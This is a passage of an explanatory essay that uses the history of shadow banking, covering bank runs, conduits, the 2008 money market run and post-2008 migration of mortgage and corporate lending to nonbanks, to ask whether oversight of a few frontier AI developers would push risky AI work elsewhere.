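# Shadow banking as a warning for AI oversight: does risky activity move away from the firms that regulators watch?

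## What is shadow banking, and what might it warn AI regulators about?

Shadow banking is bank-like lending and borrowing by firms or funds outside bank supervision. It includes money market funds, mortgage companies and some investment funds. Paul McCulley of the investment firm PIMCO coined the phrase, but official bodies now use the more neutral term "nonbank financial intermediation". Part of the sector's growth seems to have come from the rules on banks themselves. When a rule makes a loan more expensive for a bank to hold, another firm or fund may hold it instead. Lawmakers and AI companies are now working out oversight that would fall mainly on a handful of large developers, which raises the question of whether risky AI work could move in the same way.

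### Why banks are fragile

A bank borrows money from depositors, who can ask for it back at any time, and lends it to households and companies, which repay over years. Suppose a bank has 100 million of loans, financed with 92 million of deposits and 8 million of its owners' money. The 8 million is its capital, the amount the owners would have left if the bank collected every loan and repaid every depositor. Because capital is this remainder, not cash in a vault, losses reduce it first.

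Each row below the first is a separate event that strikes this same bank.

| Event | Loans | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Borrowers default on 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Borrowers default on 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| Depositors withdraw 20, and the bank sells loans at 80% of face value to pay them | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Depositors withdraw 40, and the bank sells at the same price | 50 | 52 | −2 |

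If loans worth 5 default, only the owners lose money. If loans worth 10 default, the bank owes more than it has. In the last two rows, no loans default. But loans are hard to sell quickly, and if buyers will pay only 80 for every 100, the bank must sell 25 of loans to pay out 20, and 50 to pay out 40. Its capital runs out once depositors have withdrawn 32, just over a third of their deposits. Selling every loan would raise 80, so the first 80 of deposits withdrawn would be paid in full and the last 12 would get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if they think every loan is sound, and the resulting rush to withdraw is called a run.

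Governments have two standard remedies for bank runs. Deposit insurance guarantees people's money even if the bank fails, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw it. Central banks also lend to banks against the loans they hold. Faced with withdrawals of 20, the bank above could borrow 20 instead of selling at a loss, and keep its 8 of capital. Both remedies use public money to back private lending decisions, and insured depositors have little reason to check what the bank does with their deposits. The state therefore checks through prudential supervision, which is continuing official oversight of a firm's capital, liquidity (its ability to find cash quickly) and risk-taking, meant to keep the firm from failing.

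That bargain is the modern rationale for bank oversight, but it doesn't fully explain how oversight began. A May 2026 speech on the website of the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, traces American bank oversight to around the turn of the 19th century, when private banks issued their own notes. Federal deposit insurance came only in 1933.

Bank supervisors do much more than check compliance with written rules. According to Wills in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, they read internal documents, question employees at every level, review new products before launch and demand changes when they dislike a pattern. This takes so many people that no agency could do it for thousands of firms. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve kept a team of 15 to 20 staff on each of the eight most important bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of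 AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Supervision does not always work, either. In the spring of 2023 regulators closed three supervised banks: First Republic Bank, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks them as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. A comparison of firms inside and outside supervision therefore can't assume that the supervised firms are safe.

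### The same business on the other side of the line

Now suppose a fund buys the same 100 of loans. Its investors put in 8, and it borrows the other 92 overnight from money managers, who can refuse to renew the next day. The arithmetic in the table still applies, with lenders refusing to renew instead of depositors withdrawing. But the fund's lenders have no deposit insurance, the fund has no ordinary right to borrow from the central bank, and no bank supervisor will object if it operates with 3 of capital instead of 8.

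Many nonbank lenders are nothing like this. A pension fund can hold loans funded with money that nobody may withdraw for twenty years, so it cannot suffer a run. Estimates of the sector's size therefore vary widely, depending on whether they include such lenders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries, put all nonbank financial assets at $256.8 trillion for 2024, about half of the world's financial assets. It put the part most likely to pose bank-like risks at $76.3 trillion.

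The regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms or activities that a set of rules covers and those it leaves out. A firm practises regulatory arbitrage when it changes the form or place of an activity, but not its substance, to come under lighter rules. Migration is the wider term for activity moving from overseen firms to others because of the oversight. Lending that leaves banks for other reasons, such as a rival's better software, is not migration in this sense.

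People close to bank supervision treat the migration of risky activity out of banks as a fact. *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), mentions in passing that systemic risk (the risk of a breakdown across the whole financial system) has been in shadow banking since the rules on banks tightened after 2008. The trade publication Central Banking reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, holds that the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, have driven banks out of traditional loans. Neither statement is a measurement. Wood, in *Supervisors on the tracks of shadow banks*, compares financial risk to a lump of dough or clay, which changes shape when squeezed but keeps its volume. The comparison goes too far, because risk has no fixed volume. The same loan is less dangerous in a pension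 fund than in a fund that borrows overnight, so moving some loans out of banks may make the system safer. Wood also describes the movement of risk out of banks as something the new rules intended.

How easily an activity can move outside the regulatory perimeter depends partly on what triggers the rules. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of its size, spending or legal status. For example, a rule might require banks with more than a certain amount of assets to hold 10 of capital for every 100 of loans. Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who does a particular thing, such as a rule that whoever makes a mortgage must check the borrower's income.

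Each type catches things the other misses. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, points to the insurer AIG, which failed in the 2007–2009 crisis after losses in separate lines of business that turned out to move together. An agency that looks at one activity at a time could easily miss that link, and one that examines the whole firm has a better chance of catching it. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, by contrast, more than 1,000 smaller institutions failed, and a list of the largest firms would not have helped. The briefing also warns that regulating by institution could "backfire" by pushing riskier activities into firms that nobody regulates for safety.

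### The argument, carried over to AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. The term "frontier" goes back to a July 2023 white paper, and some of its authors later wrote in Lawfare that they had meant highly capable general models that might have dangerous abilities. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws and proposals use a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, to decide which models or companies they cover. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), only a handful of models on the market exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has borrowed the phrase "regulatory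 perimeter" for this sort of line, and complained that one such threshold was just above the largest model then in operation and so excluded every existing system. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so once it has been downloaded, supervisors have no single firm to inspect.

According to the migration argument, oversight focused on a few firms reduces total risk less than it seems to, because others take up the risky activity. The argument depends on five premises.

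1. Oversight falls on a few named or large firms.
2. It makes a risky activity dearer for them, in money, delay or products they have to give up.
3. Others can carry on the same activity.
4. Authorities see less of those others.
5. Harm that arises there still reaches the public.

Any one of them can be false while the others are true. If training a dangerous model costs billions and only the overseen firms can raise the money, the third is false and the work cannot move elsewhere. If an unsupervised fund loses only the money of the few people who chose to invest in it, the fifth is false and the public need not worry. The second is a matter of degree, because a small extra cost will not move an activity away from firms that have the best engineers, the most computers and the customers.

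The weak form of the conclusion is that oversight achieves less than it seems to, and the strong form is that it raises total risk. The weak form can be true without the strong one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an activity causes 10 units of expected harm a year without oversight, and oversight would reduce this to 4 if all of the activity stayed with the overseen firms. If half of it moves to firms exactly as careless as everyone was before, the half that stayed causes 2 units and the half that left causes 5, for a total of 7. An official who looks only at the overseen firms sees harm fall from 10 to 2 and is badly misled, but the public is still better off than with no oversight. On these assumptions, the total can never exceed 10, even if all of the activity moves.

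For the strong form to hold, the newcomers must be worse than the large firms would have been without oversight, or the move must increase the total amount of the activity. If the newcomers are twice as harmful, the whole activity in their hands would cause harm of 20, compared with 10 from the large firms without oversight. If half of it moves, the large firms cause 2 and the newcomers cause 10, for a total of 12, so oversight has increased the harm. In this example, that happens once more than three-eighths of the activity has moved. The strong form therefore needs a sixth premise, which is not in the list above. It is not obvious from reasoning alone whether that premise holds for AI, since a small developer may have poor security and no safety staff, but it may also have a weaker model.

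### Who has borrowed from finance, and for what

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, also helps pay for AI data centres. Who loses money if those loans go bad is a separate question from where risky AI development takes place.

Most people who cite finance in AI policy are arguing for more oversight of large companies. Some draw loose analogies. West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario* (2024), an opinion piece, uses a bank run and a bailout to argue for checks on AI labs, and Gruver (2026), in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, likens today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. Others propose specific rules. Wills would legally bar developers that do not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation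 in Frontier AI Governance*, cite financial regulation as a precedent for rules that apply to large AI developers as firms. The LessWrong essay on continuous supervision argues that the banking model is affordable for AI because only three to six US companies work at the frontier, but it concedes the third premise, that the model may become impractical if capabilities keep getting cheaper to reproduce.

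In 2026, the most popular financial model for AI oversight has been the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the brokerage industry that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under a government agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an AI version on July 14. Within days, according to Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 29, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) describes the document as leaving audits to the companies'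 own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Such light oversight gives little support to the second premise, because firms have hardly any reason to move activity to avoid it.

Critics of these plans also argue from finance, but they worry mostly about who ends up controlling the regulator, rather than about risky activity moving to firms that regulators don't watch. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for an industry body but fears a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the division of labour between industry experts and government would last, given the record of securities self-regulation. Thomas, who favours the FINRA model, comes closer to addressing migration. He would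 let the authorities designate, case by case, new companies "plainly structured to evade the rules".

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It recommends a bank-style regime for AI, but lists "shadow AI", work pushed underground and regulatory havens among the ways such a regime could fail.

Two other works support only part of the argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball expects the ability to develop AI to spread quickly to smaller actors whose practices the state will struggle to observe. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five routes by which AI could escape controls on computing power: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. The initials spell SHADOW, which is the list's only resemblance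 to shadow banking. Both works describe diffusion, the spread of a capability to more developers that would happen without any oversight. Diffusion can make the third and fourth premises true, but it cannot show that oversight caused any activity to move. A regulator who mistakes diffusion for migration will blame the rules for something that falling costs would have caused anyway.

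## How did banking activity grow outside bank supervision before 2008?

Bank-like business grew outside US bank supervision before 2008 partly because of the rules on banks. Those rules helped create money market funds in the 1970s and, later, vehicles called conduits. The rules had less influence on the overnight borrowing by Wall Street's investment banks that was at the centre of the 2008 panic.

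### Caps on deposit interest

In 1933 Congress barred US banks from paying interest on money customers could withdraw on demand, and told the Federal Reserve to cap the rates banks paid on savings. Many people blamed the bank failures of the Depression on competition for deposits, which had led banks to buy risky securities to cover the interest. The caps, known as Regulation Q, hardly mattered for about thirty years. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government) generally paid less than 0.25% in 1936, when banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5%. The Federal Reserve often raised the caps, but for much of the next fifteen years savers could earn more outside a bank than in one.

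Banks gave away toasters and umbrellas to keep their customers, but still lost deposits. Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, used records of individual banks from 1959 onwards and found that their lending growth fell sharply when caps on deposit interest rates stopped them from paying depositors more.

The first money market fund opened in 1972. Such a fund pools savers' money, buys Treasury bills and commercial paper (short-term IOUs that companies sell to raise cash), and passes on the interest less a fee. Customers could withdraw their money on any day at a fixed $1.00 a share, and some funds let them write cheques. There were 36 funds in 1975, 90 in 1980 and 649 in 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025). In 1979 a savings bank asked the US Justice Department whether the funds broke the law that reserved deposits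 and cheques for banks. The department concluded that they did not, because the customers were legally shareholders and the cheque-writing was a "formality". This was a nearly pure case of regulatory arbitrage, though the legal difference did matter because shareholders, unlike insured depositors, have to bear losses.

Two years later Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked Congress to make the funds keep reserves at the central bank, as banks had to. The industry and its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), talked Congress out of the idea. Instead, Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that phased out the caps on banks' savings rates. But the funds kept growing after the caps had gone, so repealing a rule does not necessarily bring back the business that left because of it. The funds may have kept growing partly because banks still had to hold reserves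 that earned no interest, which left the funds with a cost advantage.

The fixed price also made the funds prone to runs. Suppose a fund has 100 million shares at $1.00 and its securities lose $1 million in value. If the holders of half the shares withdraw at the full price, they lose nothing, and $49 million remains for the other 50 million shares, or 98 cents each. Marcia Stigum described this danger in a 1978 textbook. But for thirty years the firms that ran the funds covered almost every loss to protect their reputations, and only one small fund, in 1994, paid investors less than a dollar a share. No rule required the firms to cover losses or the funds to hold capital against them. Volcker later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, that this arrangement was "kind of a free ride", according to the commission's *Shadow Banking*.

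### How a conduit saved a bank its capital

Money market funds needed safe, short-term investments, and by 2007 the largest supply came from conduits. A conduit is a shell company that a sponsor, usually a bank, sets up to hold loans and securities. Like a bank, it used short-term borrowing to fund longer-term assets, but it borrowed from money market funds instead of depositors. It typically bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off, and raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper that fell due within 30 days. When one batch fell due, the conduit sold another to repay it.

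The funds bought the paper because the sponsor guaranteed it. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows how the wording of that guarantee determined how much capital the bank had to hold. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay the paper whatever happened to the loans, and regulators treated this like keeping the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay only if the loans were not in default, so regulators treated it as cover for a temporary shortage of cash. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The paper nearly always fell due before the loans counted as in default, so a liquidity guarantee covered almost everything that a credit guarantee did.

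The bank in the previous section has 100 of loans and 8 of capital, which is the minimum if the rules require capital of 8% against ordinary loans. If the bank moves the loans to a conduit, the conduit pays for them by selling 100 of commercial paper.

| Where the loans are | Capital the bank must hold | Who bears most of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's own books | 8 | The bank |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 8 | The bank |
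| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US before July 2004 | 0 | The bank |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US under the July 2004 rule | 0.8 | The bank |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Spain or Portugal | 8 | The bank |

The 0.8 comes from a rule that counted only a tenth of the guaranteed amount, so the bank held capital equal to 8% of 10 instead of 8% of 100. US banks also had to pass a cruder test, which compared their capital with all the assets on their books. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts in similar vehicles, and accounting standard-setters then tried to put conduits back on the banks' books. Most large US banks avoided this by selling outsiders a note that would absorb the conduit's expected loss. By one industry estimate, these notes came to about 0.1% of the conduits' assets, and the banks kept the risk of larger losses.

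Conduits were profitable only because they let banks hold less capital. Acharya and colleagues estimate that a conduit earned a bank about 0.1% of its assets a year, or $100,000 on $100 million of loans. They also estimate that financing with capital instead of short-term debt cost an extra 5% or so of the capital each year. Holding $8 million of capital against the loans would therefore have cost $400,000 a year, more than the conduit earned, while holding $800,000 would have cost $40,000 and left a profit.

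Evidence suggests that the capital rule contributed to the growth of conduits. The amount of conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and resumed rapid growth in late 2004, after bank regulators had confirmed that conduits would not need full capital. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Those were also years of a housing boom, so the timing alone is weak evidence. But finance companies and mortgage lenders, which faced looser capital rules or none, also sponsored conduits, and their use of liquidity guarantees did not jump after 2004. Spanish and Portuguese banks, which would have saved no capital by using conduits, did not sponsor any.

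Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large banks in the US and Europe from 2000 to 2006. They found that banks with less equity for their size sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity to total assets was associated with a fall in such paper equal to about 40% of the average. They found no such relation for credit guarantees, an almost identical product that didn't reduce the capital banks had to hold. But when they used the capital ratio that regulators enforced instead of plain equity, the relation was not statistically significant. They argue that banks used conduits to keep that ratio looking healthy, which is plausible but makes their hypothesis harder to refute. This is still unusually good evidence that a rule moved an activity, at least from banks to shell companies closely tied to them.

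### Borrowing overnight against bonds

Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns traded securities and advised companies. For funding, they relied heavily on repurchase agreements, or repos, rather than insured deposits. A repo is a loan in the form of a sale. A dealer sells a bond today and agrees to buy it back tomorrow for slightly more, and the difference is the interest. The lender pays a little less than the bond is worth. This gap, called the haircut, protects the lender if the dealer fails.

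With a haircut of 2%, a dealer can hold $100 of bonds with only $2 of its own money. If lenders then ask for 10%, the dealer must find another $8 at once or sell bonds. If they refuse to renew the loan, it must find $98. This danger exists even when the bonds are good, because many repo lenders were money market funds that wanted their cash back on time and did not want to seize and sell securities. William Dudley of the New York Federal Reserve told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that such lenders tend to "run rather than take the collateral".

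Repo funding is a much weaker example of migration than conduits are, because nobody had to move this borrowing out of a bank to escape a rule. Dealers used it because it was cheap and convenient, and it also let them operate with far less capital than bank supervisors would have accepted. The connection with bank rules is mostly indirect. Regulation Q had helped create the money market funds, which then had cash to lend.

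The growth of these markets also led to looser rules for banks. As savers and borrowers went elsewhere, banks complained to Congress and their regulators that they could not compete. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the authorities "slowly but steadily" removed long-standing restrictions. Supervised firms became riskier partly because unsupervised firms had taken their customers. The simple argument that risky activity moves to unsupervised firms leaves out this effect.

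By the time the crisis began, loans often passed through long chains of firms. A finance company made a mortgage, a conduit held it for a while, a dealer packaged it with other mortgages into securities, and a money market fund supplied cash at the end of the chain. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a study for the New York Federal Reserve, describes seven such steps for poor-quality mortgages and usually three for car loans or credit card debt. It puts the shadow system's liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for banks.

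The $22 trillion is a gross figure that overstates the credit shadow banks supplied. If a money market fund buys a conduit's debt, the total counts both the debt and the fund's shares, although only one borrower got a loan. The total also includes the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which Congress created and which were not a way to avoid bank rules. Banks themselves also held many of the securities. The figure therefore shows how much borrowing depended on investors without deposit insurance, but not how much activity the rules had driven out of banks.

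### The runs of 2007 and 2008

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer fairly value their US mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid for overnight money jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. The amount of asset-backed commercial paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Kacperczyk and Schnabl note that other kinds of commercial paper held steady over the year to August 2008, so lenders were withdrawing from conduits in particular.

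When investors would not buy new paper, the guarantees required sponsors to repay the old paper in full. Acharya and colleagues tracked every conduit through December 2008. They found that investors were repaid on time for 97.5% of the paper by value, and that no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted. Sponsors had passed on some risk where guarantees were weaker. In structured investment vehicles, a type of conduit that also issued uninsured longer-term debt, 16.6% of the paper defaulted. The losses on the assets are uncertain because conduits did not publish them. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion.

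Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion of conduit paper with $1.3 billion of capital. It needed a rescue on August 17, eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement. Citigroup also had more conduit paper ($92.7 billion) than capital ($90.9 billion), but it had far larger resources, and its conduits alone did not make it fail.

Money market funds that held bad conduit paper in 2007 survived because their sponsors again covered the losses. In 2008, the sponsor of the Reserve Primary Fund, the oldest money market fund, did not. The fund had $65 billion of assets at the end of August, including $785 million of Lehman's debt. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, and the next day the fund cut its share price to 97 cents. By then its assets had fallen by more than 60% since Sunday, and it told investors that they might wait a week for their money,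 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Money market fund ‘breaks the buck’ on Lehman IOUs* (2008).

The Lehman debt was only 1.2% of the fund, so even a total loss on it would by itself have left each share worth nearly 99 cents. Gordon (2014) attributes the lower price to the expected cost of selling the fund's other assets in a hurry. By that account, the run was on course to cost investors more than Lehman's failure did. Akay, Griffiths and Winters (2015) argue in *Reserve Primary* that the fund would probably have survived if its managers had kept to the cautious principles they had followed for more than thirty years.

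Investors could not easily tell which fund would be next. They withdrew $210 billion from money market funds in two days, according to the trade press article *Money Funds Lost $210 Billion, or 7% of Assets, Following Lehman Collapse* in Financial Planning. Withdrawals from funds that held more than government debt totaled over $400 billion. One of these funds, Putnam Prime, stopped withdrawals. Much of the money moved to funds that held only Treasury debt, so it stayed in the industry but was no longer lent to the companies that had been borrowing it. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later explained how losses on Lehman's debt led to a run on the funds, and how that run led to trouble for General Motors, according to Crane Data.

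On Friday, September 19, the US Treasury announced a temporary guarantee for money market funds, and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy commercial paper from the funds. Customers who had accepted the risk of loss in return for higher interest now had public protection, which their funds had not paid for in advance. Money market funds needed help again in March 2020.

### Unsupervised does not mean obscure

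The conduits do not fit the common view that rules on banks pushed risk to places where regulators could not see it. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of conduit paper at the start of 2007, and the four US agencies that exempted conduits from full capital requirements in July 2004 were those banks' own supervisors. The exemption was public. A 2003 guide from the rating agency Moody's had explained that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital, and Citigroup described its conduits in its filings. American supervisors could have required full capital, as Spain and Portugal did, but they seem to have been confident in the sponsors. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the Federal Reserve believed that the large commercial banks were well run and could support the shadow system if it got into trouble. The banks did support it, through their guarantees,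 and the losses nearly destroyed some of them.

The fourth premise of the migration argument, that authorities see less of whoever takes up the activity, therefore needs to be split in two. An authority may not know that a firm is taking a risk. Or it may know, or might be able to find out by asking, but lack the power or the will to intervene. The firms of 2008 show that a firm can be well known without being supervised.

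| | Well known to the public | Little known outside finance |
|---|---|---|
| Under bank supervision | Citigroup | Sachsen Landesbank |
| Outside bank supervision | Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, AIG | Grampian Funding, the largest conduit |

A public register of large financial firms would have included Lehman, Bear Stearns and AIG, but it would not have prevented their failures. Lehman was one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, and AIG, which a US council later designated as systemically important, was among the largest insurers in the world. Bear Stearns had already collapsed in March 2008, six months before Lehman, when its lenders stopped renewing their loans and JPMorgan Chase bought it with the Federal Reserve's help. All three firms had some oversight. The SEC had run a voluntary programme since 2004 that looked at the capital of the big investment banks, and a savings-bank regulator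 was responsible for AIG's parent company. But neither arrangement came close to continuous bank supervision backed by the power to require more capital.

Grampian Funding was closer to the obscure firm in the usual account of shadow banking. It had $37.9 billion of paper outstanding, and probably few people outside the money markets had heard of it. But its sponsor was HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, so a supervisor could have found it by asking a bank that was already under supervision. An independent firm would have been harder to find.

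### Arbitrage, or housing and debt?

The Cato Institute's *Why Shadow Banking Didn't Cause the Financial Crisis* (2022) rejects the claim, common among supporters of stricter regulation, that shadow banks were the main drivers of the turmoil. Another explanation is falling house prices and too much debt. American households had borrowed more than they could repay, and financial firms of every legal type had bought mortgage securities with too little capital to absorb the losses. Supervised firms failed for this reason too, including Washington Mutual, a savings bank with large mortgage holdings whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also lists excessive borrowing and risk-taking by households and Wall Street among the causes, alongside failures of regulation.

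Bernanke told the same inquiry that likely losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) were "clearly not large enough on their own" to explain the size of the crisis. He put more weight on the system's vulnerabilities and on gaps in the government's powers to respond. The runs support his view, since a loss of 1.2% at one fund led to withdrawals of hundreds of billions of dollars from others. The crisis began with housing losses and spread through short-term borrowing. But most of that borrowing was not done to get around bank capital rules. Lehman, for example, would have been just as exposed to its repo lenders if no bank had set up a conduit.

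The conduit data give some idea of how much the arbitrage itself contributed. Acharya and colleagues calculate that the 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed about $69 billion more capital if the assets had stayed on their books. That is close to their lowest estimate of the losses and about a third of their highest, so the extra capital might not have covered the losses. They think an 8% capital requirement would still have prevented much of the damage, because it would have made conduits unprofitable and banks would probably not have set them up. Data on conduits alone cannot show whether other lenders would then have funded the same mortgages.

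## How much lending left the banks because of tighter rules after 2008?

Tighter rules and supervision explain a large part of the growth in US nonbank mortgage lending after 2008, about 60% by the best-known estimate. They also moved some risky company loans out of banks. It is harder to tell how much of the lending that banks gave up reappeared elsewhere. The clearest estimate is about a third, from British data that end in 2007.

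It is hard to isolate the effect of tighter rules because, within a few years, banks came out of the crisis short of capital, online lenders improved, and Congress and the regulators rewrote the rules. Any of these changes could explain why bank lending fell and nonbank lending rose. Economists have therefore looked for rules that affected some banks, places or loans much more than others, and compared what happened to each.

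### Mortgages

In 2007 nonbanks made about 30% of new US home loans. By 2015 they made 50% of all new home loans and about 75% of those insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that helps people with lower incomes to borrow. Nonbanks take no deposits. They sell each loan within weeks, often to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and lend the money again.

Some of this growth was recovery. Many nonbank lenders went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks after investors stopped buying their riskier loans in 2007, so a count from 2008 starts near a low point. But most of the growth came after 2011, when the new bank rules were also taking effect.

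In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) studied four burdens that fell mainly on banks. Banks had to build up more capital. New rules made it costlier for them to own mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. Banks also paid large settlements in lawsuits over loans from before and during the crisis, and 98% of the suits in the data were against banks. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a supervisor with a reputation for being lax, and stricter agencies took over its banks in 2011.

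Each burden was heavier in some counties than in others, because different banks lend in different places. Buchak and colleagues measured each county's exposure using the banks that lent there in 2008, then checked whether nonbanks had grown more by 2015 in the more exposed counties. Each row of the table gives the extra nonbank growth in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

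| Burden on local banks | Extra rise in nonbanks' market share (percentage points) | Extra rise in nonbank lending (% of all 2008 lending) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger increase in capital | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| More servicing rights relative to capital | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Larger lawsuit settlements | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| More loans from banks under the abolished supervisor | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| *Average rise across counties, for comparison* | *about 20* | *27* |

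The last column is there because market shares can mislead. Suppose banks lend 70 and nonbanks lend 30, and a rule makes the banks cut back to 30. The nonbank share rises from 30% to 50%, even though nonbanks still lend only 30. In the actual data, nonbanks did lend more where banks were under more pressure, but they filled only part of the gap.

The timing is also consistent with tighter rules causing the shift. The nonbank share jumped in 2011 in the counties most exposed to the change of supervisor. In the counties most exposed to the servicing rule, it jumped in 2013, when the Federal Reserve made that rule final. The banks that most needed capital may have lent where the housing bust was worst, so the bust could explain the shift instead. But a local slump would have hurt nonbanks as well, and they were expanding in those places.

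The 60% figure comes from a different exercise. Buchak and colleagues built a model of the market for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy. In it, borrowers choose between banks, ordinary nonbanks and online nonbanks, and care about convenience as well as the interest rate. Regulation enters the model as γ, the chance that a bank is able to lend to a given borrower at all. The model sets γ to 1 in 2008, and for later years it follows from this equation:

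log γ = log(s_b / s_n) + α(r_b − r_n) + q_n

Here s_b and s_n are the market shares of a typical bank and a typical ordinary nonbank, r_b and r_n are their interest rates, and α measures how strongly borrowers react to rates. The last term, q_n, is the convenience of an ordinary nonbank compared with a bank, held at its 2008 value. If the two always charge the same rate and the bank's market share falls from four times the nonbank's to twice, γ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the whole fall counts as an effect of regulation.

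With γ estimated for each year, the model can simulate 2008 to 2015 without the heavier regulatory burden on banks, without the improvement in online lending technology, or without both. Without both, nonbanks would hardly have grown. The heavier burden alone adds 12 percentage points to their market share. Better technology alone adds about 6, because online lenders gain roughly 8 and other nonbanks lose 2. The actual rise was about 20 points, so regulation accounts for about 60% of it and technology for about 30%, leaving about 2 points that neither explains.

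Nobody observed γ, which is the estimate's obvious weakness. The 60% includes anything that put banks at a disadvantage to ordinary nonbanks without showing up in interest rates. That would include borrowers losing trust in banks after the crisis, or bank managers losing interest in mortgages. Interest rates give the estimate some support. Banks and nonbanks charged similar borrowers the same rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point on average, and online lenders charged about 0.13 points more than banks. So nonbanks were not winning customers by passing on the savings from lighter rules, and it looks more likely that banks were turning borrowers away.

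"Regulation" here includes lawsuits over old loans and a change of supervisor, as well as capital rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, concluded from a richer model that constraints such as the risk of lawsuits and enforcement had moved more mortgages to nonbanks than higher capital requirements had. Written capital rules therefore probably account for the smaller part of the 60%.

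### Loans to companies

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several lenders share. Nonbanks held about 20% of US syndicated term loans (loans of a fixed sum for a fixed period) in 1993 and about 70% in 2014. Their share grew especially fast between 2002 and 2006, so rules introduced after 2008 cannot explain most of the rise.

Capital rules explain some of the shift from banks to nonbanks. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a confidential register in which US supervisors record each year who owns each part of every large syndicated loan. Since several banks usually hold parts of the same loan, the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same borrower at the same time. A bank that sells its part while the others keep theirs is probably reacting to its own position, not to bad news about the borrower. Banks with less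 capital sold more, especially when capital was scarce, and they were most likely to sell troubled loans, which require more capital. A fall of one standard deviation in bank capital raised the nonbank share of a loan by 3.25 percentage points, or about 14% of the average share.

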